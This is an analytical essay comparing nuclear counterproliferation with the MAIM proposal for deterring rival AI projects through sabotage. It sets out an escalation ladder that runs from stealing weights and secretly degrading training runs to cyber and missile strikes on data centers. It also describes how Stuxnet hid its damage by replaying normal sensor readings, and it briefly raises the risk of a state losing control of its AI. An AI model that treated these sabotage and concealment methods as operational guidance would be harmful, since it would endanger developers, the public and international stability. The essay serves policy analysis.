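# What nuclear counterproliferation campaigns imply for sabotaging rival AI projects

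## What counterproliferation is, and what an AI project is made of

Counterproliferation is action by one state to stop or slow another state's weapons program, by sabotage, interdiction (seizing shipments in transit), covert action or military strike. The best-known targets are nuclear. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Some strategists now expect states to treat rival AI projects similarly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They most fear a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

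Nonproliferation is the older and broader effort to use rules to stop weapons from spreading. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, signatories without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities, and exporting countries coordinate controls on what they sell. In *Nonproliferation with Attitude*, a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) said that nonproliferation builds barriers against the flow of dangerous technology, while counterproliferation targets particular shipments, brokers or front companies. He conceded that no official definition exists, and sources classify some tools differently. Ford counted sanctions as a counterproliferation tool, while the Congressional Research Service, in *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists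 them under nonproliferation and puts cyber operations, special forces and interdiction under counterproliferation.

Force has played a secondary role in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that only nine countries have them mainly because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. He credits security guarantees, international controls and the pressure of sanctions and air strikes, but thinks a shared norm against acquiring the weapon may have mattered more than any of them. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty before anyone bombed them, and suppliers had agreed to restrict what those states could buy to rebuild. AI has nothing comparable. No treaty forbids a country to train a powerful model, and Robichaud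 notes that people do not yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe.

The public record of counterproliferation also leans toward operations that were too visible to hide or that somebody later disclosed. Ford said that officials can seldom discuss their successes, and that they often prefer to let a smuggler blame bad luck or a crooked partner.

### The path to a bomb

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a working weapon design and a means of delivery.

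It can get the material in two ways. One is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to typically less than 5 percent for power reactors, or about 90 percent for weapons. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 a little more with each pass. The other is to run uranium fuel in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium in a chemical plant.

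Most of the work in enrichment comes early. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 900 grams of uranium-235. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need nearly 130 kilograms of natural uranium to get that amount, but only 22.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, or 1.5 kilograms at 60 percent. A country that can make reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the work toward a bomb. *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that this is why monitoring is so difficult. Breakout time is the time a country with an existing enrichment plant would need to make enough material for one weapon.

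Weapon design comes next. In an implosion device, a shell of high explosive squeezes the nuclear material evenly until it can sustain a chain reaction. Engineers have to cast and machine the uranium metal into a core. The device also has to fit on something that can carry it. Iran's weapons program, which US intelligence believes stopped in 2003, was working toward a warhead for the Shahab-3 ballistic missile.

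Fissile material is usually the bottleneck. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that specialists widely regard obtaining it as the hardest task in making a nuclear weapon. As Robichaud observes, the knowledge of how to build a bomb did not stay secret for long. Producing the material, however, requires large industrial plants. Those plants are the classic chokepoint, an input that a program cannot do without and cannot quickly replace.

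The bottleneck can move, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) shows it shifting in Iran from making the material to building the weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that making enough material for one weapon would have taken at least a year. US intelligence estimated that the remaining weapon work would also take about a year, and Iran could have done both at once. Iran later exceeded the caps, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that making the material would take "probably less than one week". Estimates for the weapon work had fallen much less: a State Department official gave about a year in 2022, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said "several months" in 2023. A state in that position has already done the hard part of making the material and has the product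 in storage. The IAEA assesses that Iran's enriched uranium, including about 441 kilograms of the gas at up to 60 percent, is still in the country after the strikes of June 2025 and those that began in February 2026.

Iran's engineers had also learned to run better centrifuges, and no agreement could undo that. State Department officials said that because of this knowledge, even a full return to the deal would have left Iran less than a year from enough material for a weapon. Such skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey.

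### The path to a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, lists extensive data, specialized labor and compute as things a developer must have. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The report estimates that acquiring all of these from scratch for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

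Very few plants make AI chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is itself scarce. Even a determined buyer can do little about these limits, as China's Huawei shows. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei's usable supply of this memory in 2026 is 1/73 of Nvidia's. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output of AI computing power would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

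Once the chips, power and data are in place, researchers begin pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that its outputs better match the patterns in that data. The developer stores the weights as a file. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to an Epoch estimate cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

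Later training refines the pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt many tasks and adjusts the weights toward whatever scored well. Inference, the next phase, means running the trained model to answer questions or do work. Pretraining still needs the most compute and the most traffic between chips, Rahman writes, and the later phases are easier to spread over separate machines. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute during inference. So a developer that already has good weights still needs many chips to get the most out of those weights.

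Developers like to gather their chips in one place, although they can also train a single model across several sites. Rahman gives three practical reasons: the chips can exchange data over very fast links, they can share memory, which makes hardware failures less disruptive, and one crew can maintain them all. This has produced some of the largest industrial sites ever built for computing.

The largest data center that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In November 2026 Epoch AI put its computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts, with the capacity of about 1.48 million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's usual unit of comparison. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the first cluster of about 110,000 processors seems to have been running by October, powered by gas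 turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a capital cost of $35.8 billion as of August 2026, when the site was about a quarter smaller. All of these figures for the site are estimates from satellite images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

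A rough calculation gives a feel for what such a site can do. In August its chips had a combined peak speed of 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> low-precision operations per second. At that speed, GPT-5's training compute would take a little over eight hours:

6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> = 30,000 seconds

Chips run well below peak performance in real training, so a day or two is more realistic, and developers have surely moved on to bigger runs since. SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Epoch cautions that a whole data center need not serve a single training run. The world's total compute had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so Colossus 2, the largest site, holds less than a tenth of it.

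### The two lists side by side

| Part of the program | Nuclear weapon | Frontier AI model | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium | Training data | Physical for the bomb, knowledge for AI |
| Machines that process it | Centrifuges, or a reactor and a chemical plant | AI chips in data centers | Physical |
| Source of the machines | Makers of specialized parts | A few chip and memory plants | Physical |
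| Energy | Electricity | Electricity, over a gigawatt at the largest sites | Physical |
| Method | Weapon design, enrichment technique | Algorithms and training code | Knowledge |
| Skill | Physicists and engineers | Researchers and engineers | People |
| Result of the hardest step | Kilograms of fissile material | Weights, stored as a file | Physical for the bomb, knowledge for AI |
| Use | Warhead and missile | Inference on more chips | Physical |

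Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which works for some purposes because both are scarce and governments can count and track them. But chips function more like centrifuges, since they process the raw material and can be reused. The model weights are the counterpart of the enriched uranium. A bomb uses up its uranium, which nobody can duplicate, but a developer or a thief can copy the weights as often as they like.

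Both technologies are dual use, meaning that they serve civilian and military purposes, but in different proportions. An enrichment plant makes fuel for reactors, and inspectors know fairly well what peaceful operation looks like. The AI industry is mostly commercial and very large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues give 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one covers an industry and the other a single weapons project. That difference is part of the problem for an attacker, because bombing a large data center also hits whoever is renting it, while bombing the Manhattan Project would have hit a weapons program.

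### Which lessons might carry over

The nuclear campaigns suggest four lessons about sabotage of AI projects. An attack does the most damage when it hits a bottleneck. People matter as much as equipment, because those who built a program once can build it again. Sabotage usually delays a rival's program but rarely achieves denial, which means preventing the program's success for good. Keeping the operation secret makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate.

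The analogy may also break in three places. Developers can disperse their compute so that no single site is indispensable. Weights can be copied exactly, so they can survive the loss of the data center that produced them. And the chips an AI project uses also serve paying customers, many of them in countries outside the dispute.

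## The 2025 proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already written in TIME in 2023 that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay on the newer proposal, opens by quoting that line. Yudkowsky wanted strikes to enforce an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will sabotage each other without any agreement, because each will fear for its own survival.

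### Why they expect sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so much faster than anyone else that it would soon dominate its rivals. With what they call subnuclear dominance, it could subdue opponents while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", even a nuclear-armed rival would be helpless, because the leading state could find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down its missiles.

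The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone. So its rivals have a reason to interfere whether they expect the project to succeed or go wrong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. It describes one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A lead of a few months could then grow into a gap that no rival could close.

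Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy and protecting one is very expensive. Nobody can currently defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and attacks on the building site. They conclude that a state trying to monopolize superintelligence must assume that somebody will disable its project before it is finished. They think this is already the situation, and that governments should recognize it and make it more stable.

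### The ladder

They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, a device that Cold War strategists used to think about how a conflict might grow.

| Rung | What Hendrycks and colleagues put there | Threshold below it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's communications, devices and buildings | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training runs, causing chips to fail more often | From watching to interfering |
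| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code | From hidden to visible damage |
| Kinetic strikes | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants | From digital to physical attack |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to things unrelated to AI | From one project to the whole country |

The proposal describes kinetic (physically destructive) strikes as probably unnecessary. To avoid needing them, it recommends that states get better at cyberattacks, some of which leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble.

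Much of the proposal's advice is meant to keep a fight over AI from turning into a war. States should explain to each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should build large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, though one such data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis. They should agree not to fortify their data centers, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let them tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify what the others are doing.

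Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to be open about the ladder and want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. That advice fits badly with the second rung, covert sabotage, which works best when the victim's engineers mistake the damage for an ordinary bug. A developer who believes he had a bug learns nothing about a rival's resolve. Christopher Ford has remarked that officials like to let a smuggler blame bad luck, which is good for counterproliferation but useless as deterrence. States could get around this by announcing that they can sabotage projects while hiding each operation, though the announcement would also prompt rivals to look harder for sabotage.

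The openness also conflicts with security at home. Elsewhere in their strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard model weights closely so that terrorists can't steal them. That security would also hinder espionage by rival states, which MAIM depends on.

### The nuclear precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases in which fear of a rising nuclear power led people toward attacking first. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Both cases show that sober people will consider a preventive attack when they think they will soon lose the chance.

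But nobody acted on either idea. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China tested its own in 1964, and the United States tolerated both. These two cases are evidence against the prediction that great powers "will not sit by quietly" while a rival pulls ahead. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, supports the prediction better because it was an actual attack, though its target was a country without nuclear weapons.

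The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being hit first. The mechanism is different. Under MAD, a state lets its rival have as many missiles as it likes and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them. Under MAIM, a state attacks the project before it is finished. Israel did the same to the reactors in Iraq and Syria. The defenders of MAIM accept this. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and compare MAIM to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.)

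MAIM differs from past counterproliferation in being mutual. The United States and Israel attacked other countries' programs without giving up any of their own, and Iran could not attack theirs in the same way. The United States and China could each sabotage the other, so a state that demanded restraint would probably have to restrain its own program too.

### What this does to the threat

MAD threatens the loss of the country, but MAIM's lower rungs threaten only the loss of the AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, pointed out that this gives a determined rival little reason to stop. Halting would mean giving up the project, so the rival loses nothing more by carrying on and being attacked.

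MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM begins as denial. For denial to work against a state that believes world dominance is within reach, the sabotage has to look nearly certain to succeed. MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, partly because developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. A state that wanted a stronger threat would have to escalate to attacks on things unrelated to AI, which would be punishment, with its added dangers.

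MIRI offers some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other. MIRI reports that progress slowed on both sides but never stopped in the games observed. This is weak evidence because such games reflect what the players and designers already believe, and MIRI calls the sample limited.

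Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone permanently. A rival that knew an intelligence recursion would attract sabotage might choose a less alarming way to develop AI. If it decided to protect its data centers instead, it would have less to spend on research, and other states could treat the fortification as evidence of hostile intent. Delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, since they hope only to postpone a dangerous project "for some years". This makes MAIM much more like the nuclear campaigns, which bought time, and a good deal weaker than the word "assured" in its name suggests.

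Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when they were attacked, the United States, China and Russia have nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that fear of retaliation can therefore deter a state from carrying out its threat of sabotage. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which in their reading left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. A missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

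Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same fact for the opposite purpose, to show that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, they write, and nobody has taken down the US power grid, although nobody knows exactly where the line is. If so, vague American threats could also deter China from the upper rungs of the MAIM ladder. The cheap, covert rungs would remain available, but they are the least likely to end a project.

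Norms are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see training an AI model as normal business and a missile aimed at a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. That is a fair historical point, but anyone attacking an AI project would have no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to cite.

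### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI lacks four of them: a clear red line (an act that triggers the threatened response), a visible attack, an attacker who can be identified, and a shared understanding of the other conditions. They consider the remaining three uncertain: forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that reliably succeeds, and weapons that don't escape their owner's control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this compares MAIM to the wrong model. They argue that a state that attacks before a project is finished doesn't need its forces to survive a first strike, and that the risk of sabotage deters even when nobody can say who did it.

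That reply does not solve the problem of setting red lines. Under MAD, a government can wait until it detects incoming missiles, but a government that plans to strike first has to decide when an unfinished project has become dangerous enough to attack.

AI progresses in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which one would prompt China to act. The United States could advance by "salami slicing", making each move too small to justify a war. They say in a footnote that nuclear proliferation has a fairly clear line, since most countries are forbidden to build the weapon. Inspectors can also measure uranium enrichment. Iran has stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level that ordinary power reactors do not use.

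Hendrycks had proposed on the social network X drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is far too late, because the time between acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software, and a decisive military advantage could be very short. This is the same problem as breakout time. An earlier line has other problems. General progress in programming also makes an AI better at AI research, so a line around dangerous capabilities would include ordinary commercial models. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. A model can also become considerably more capable after its initial training, so even a careful test at that stage may miss its later abilities.

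Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion line is specific enough, because a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI would clearly warrant disruption. They attribute to the researcher David Abecassis the worry that the recursion would be over in days or weeks, and respond that most projections allow months to years. They add that if those projections turned out to be wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

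Their second reply is that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. Besides the power grid, they cite laws that constrain people despite relying on words like "reasonable". They concede that a threat triggered by something as vague as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would not influence anyone's behavior. They propose that governments start with a somewhat ambiguous line and make it more precise through talks. If talks fail, governments can use a first, mild act of sabotage to signal that the rival has gone too far.

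Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), gives an example in the proposal's favor, in which a threat deters without an exact threshold. NATO countries haven't said exactly what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia would surely fly more aggressively if it knew they would never shoot.

The examples, a jet crossing a border and a blackout, are both events, so people can agree that they happened even if they disagree about how serious they are. Steady improvement in AI research may never produce such an event, which makes it unclear whether there is anything to respond to, as well as what the response would be. Using mild sabotage as a signal helps, provided that the victim recognizes it as sabotage and doesn't see it as an opening attack.

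MIRI proposes putting the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centers, both of which governments can see. Nuclear controls similarly concentrate on enrichment plants and reactors, well before anyone builds a warhead. Such a line would have serious drawbacks, though. MIRI accepts that it would delay other benefits of advanced AI, and it would also restrict an industry that already serves millions of paying customers.

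### Visibility

Even if two governments agreed on a line, each would have to know when the other crossed it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would. Developers might conceal data centers or spread the work across many sites. When development happens in the open, an outsider may still be unable to judge what a new model can do and how much of a military threat it is.

Satellite images can reveal a data center but not whether its chips are serving customers or running an intelligence recursion. Nuclear programs are easier to monitor because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far it has been enriched.

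Hendrycks and colleagues intended inspections to close the gap, and the threat of sabotage to secure those inspections. MIRI finds this circular. To threaten sabotage when a rival crosses a line, a state must be able to see the rival cross it, which requires the inspections that the threat was supposed to produce. A state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, but that looks more like blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

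Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need no new reason to spy on AI developers, since spying is their job, and that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state can get their information. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened states that can't see what a rival is doing may strike early or by mistake. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM at least gives such states an escalation ladder and a reason to negotiate inspections.

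Only the point about espionage answers MIRI's objection, because spying could supply enough information to make the first threats, and those threats could then win inspections. This depends on AI companies staying easy to spy on. The argument that every race has this problem may well be right. That would make the alternatives bad too, but a government might still fail to recognize the right moment to act.

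Past counterproliferation gives some reason to doubt that states could estimate when a rival AI project will become decisive. Iran's nuclear program was easier to observe than an AI project would be, yet American officials gave quite different estimates of how much work Iran had left to build a weapon. An estimate for an AI project would also have no previous case to build on.

### How likely is it?

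Hendrycks and colleagues moved between predicting that states will behave this way and recommending that they do. Delaney separates the two claims and reduces the prediction to three premises. His version has the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, although he says the roles could be reversed or Russia could take China's place.

First, China expects to be almost entirely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts the probability of this at about 70 percent. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and China has the spies to follow American developers' work. But even an early superintelligence might be unable to neutralize every Chinese nuclear warhead. Influential people in China also seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence, so they could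 be caught by surprise.

The second premise is that, given that expectation, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability at about 60 percent. China would have little reason to trust American promises about how the United States would use its dominance. But it would fear escalation, and it might decide it could keep up by stealing the weights.

Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The estimated probability of this is also about 60 percent. American voters would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than win an AI race, and China might offer to slow its own program in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or continue AI development at protected sites.

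Multiplying the three gives the overall probability:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the result as a 25 percent chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, though, the first two premises already include a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the probability that the delay happens and the United States also decides to give way. The difference matters because the nuclear cases suggest, roughly, that a campaign would delay a program without changing its owner's mind. All these numbers are one analyst's judgments, and small changes add up. Putting 80 percent on each premise would give about 51 percent, and putting 50 percent on each would give about 13 percent.

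Delaney names three questions that bear on whether governments should want MAIM: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a pause, and how one feels about a future shared with China. People who want MAIM to work should favor remote data centers and less than the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what is going on, while those who want the United States to win the race should favor fortified sites, dispersed training and a firm promise to retaliate.

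### The 2026 CNAS report

A distorted version of the proposal reached a wider public in the late summer of 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, advised then-Vice President Joe Biden and now helps run the center's Indo-Pacific program.

In its executive summary, CNAS considers what would follow if AGI were near or already here, without forecasting that it will come. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. AGI also would not bring dominance automatically, because a country would have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that might not work. This challenges the first premise of MAIM. CNAS also says that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden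 nor observable, which repeats the red-line objection.

One of its nine recommendations is to "conduct a scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others call for a better way to track the inputs to AGI, for diplomatic channels with China, and for preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary and the list of recommendations mention neither bombs nor data centers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an existing series of roughly similar exercises at RAND, in which participants work through an AI-related national security crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor.

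The more dramatic language comes from press accounts that quote Stokes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports him writing that one option is to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that kinetic attacks would be the last and most dangerous option. The phrase "the leading state" reads more like an analysis of what either country might do if it fell behind than like advice to Washington, although TechRadar presents it as advice. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, says he considers cyberattacks less dangerous because states already partly accept them as normal conduct short of war. Stokes also said that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

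At an online event about the report, Stokes went further than its recommendations. He said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The South China Morning Post, as quoted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, reported him as saying that agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

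Stokes's options follow the same order as the MAIM ladder, with infiltration and cyberattack first and missiles last. He proposed them as contingencies for the United States to study, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues proposed theirs as a standing threat that would make an attack unnecessary.

Most readers encountered a simplified account of the report. Wilkins (2026) covered it for the news site Futurism on September 4 in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The same day, an automated monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged the report as OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), with a machine-written summary that called the strikes a recommendation. The report's list of recommendations does not include strikes. TechRadar's writer asked how anyone would verify that China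 had AGI, and whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers. Under MAIM, the answer to the second question is roughly yes, because the threat is supposed to be mutual.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion piece in China's state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The piece may not reflect what Chinese officials think privately. Its writer stressed that CNAS is close to the US government and warned that ideas like these could become policy. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other to avoid misreadings, but in this case a proposal for an exercise reached Chinese readers as a plan for a preemptive strike.

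## Stuxnet: covert sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and its counterpart in AI training

Stuxnet is the best-documented covert sabotage of a nuclear program. This computer worm (malicious software that copies itself between machines) appears to have broken about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in late 2009 or early 2010. Plant managers blamed human error.

According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the operation began while Israel was pressing to bomb Natanz. George W. Bush's administration thought using force again was politically impossible after Iraq, and it feared that diplomacy would neither reassure Israel nor stop Iran. Bush asked for a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyberattack. The United States and Israel prepared it for years under the name Operation Olympic Games. Much of the public account rests on interviews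 with American officials by David Sanger of the New York Times, and it still has gaps.

The worm was one part of a longer campaign, which also included killings of Iranian scientists and tampering with parts that Iran bought abroad.

### Why centrifuges were the weak point

The centrifuges at Natanz were fragile as well as indispensable. Iran used the IR-1, an obsolete model based on a stolen European design, whose rotor turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. As it speeds up, the rotor passes through several speeds at which it shakes and can break. Too much gas inside also strains it. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to a tenth of the machines could fail in an ordinary year.

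Iran had designed the plant to tolerate these failures. It linked the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and fitted each centrifuge with valves that shut it off when it began to vibrate, so that workers could replace it while the others kept running. It also built new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve. The centrifuge was therefore only a partial chokepoint, because Iran could replace broken ones quickly.

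### How the worm did its damage

Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant whose laboratory helped decode Stuxnet, found two very different attacks in it. The older one closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the plant looked normal to its operators. It also monitored the centrifuges and stopped before it wrecked too many at once. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this attack to late 2007 and says it hit only six of the 18 cascades in a module. An attack on that scale could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

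The attackers switched to a simpler method in 2009. The new version sped the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took them through the dangerous speeds again. Langner found that this version did not replay old recordings on the operators' screens, though many accounts, including Aanonsen's, say the attack did. It suspended the normal control program, so a screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the last value from before the attack. Langner thinks an experienced worker who took off his ear protection could have heard the machines slow down.

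Langner argues that the attackers kept the damage low on purpose. If hundreds of centrifuges had shattered together, Iranian engineers would have investigated and found the cause fairly easily. Because the machines instead wore out too soon, the engineers were more likely to doubt their own competence.

### What the inspectors counted

Few people outside Iran know what happened inside the Natanz plant, but IAEA inspectors visited regularly and counted the cascades. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) tabulated the counts in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* David Albright founded the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has long followed Iran's enrichment.

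The plant had three modules of 18 cascades each. The trouble appeared in the second module. Iran was still installing centrifuges in the third, which enriched nothing in this period.

| Date of count | First module, cascades enriching | Second module, cascades enriching | Second module, under vacuum without uranium | Second module, disconnected | Centrifuges enriching in both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
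| August 12, 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4,592 |
| November 2, 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3,936 |
| January 31, 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3,772 |
| May 24, 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3,936 |
| August 28, 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 |

The last column is the number of enriching cascades multiplied by 164.

In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed, more than ever before. Within three months it had disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues infer that about 1,000 of these had broken. At the usual failure rate, a plant of that size would lose at most about 220 in three months.

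Even so, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher level for months. One likely reason is that most of the machines Iran lost weren't producing anything at the time. The table shows that 12 of the second module's cascades were running without uranium in early November, and that the number enriching was six both before and after the breakdown.

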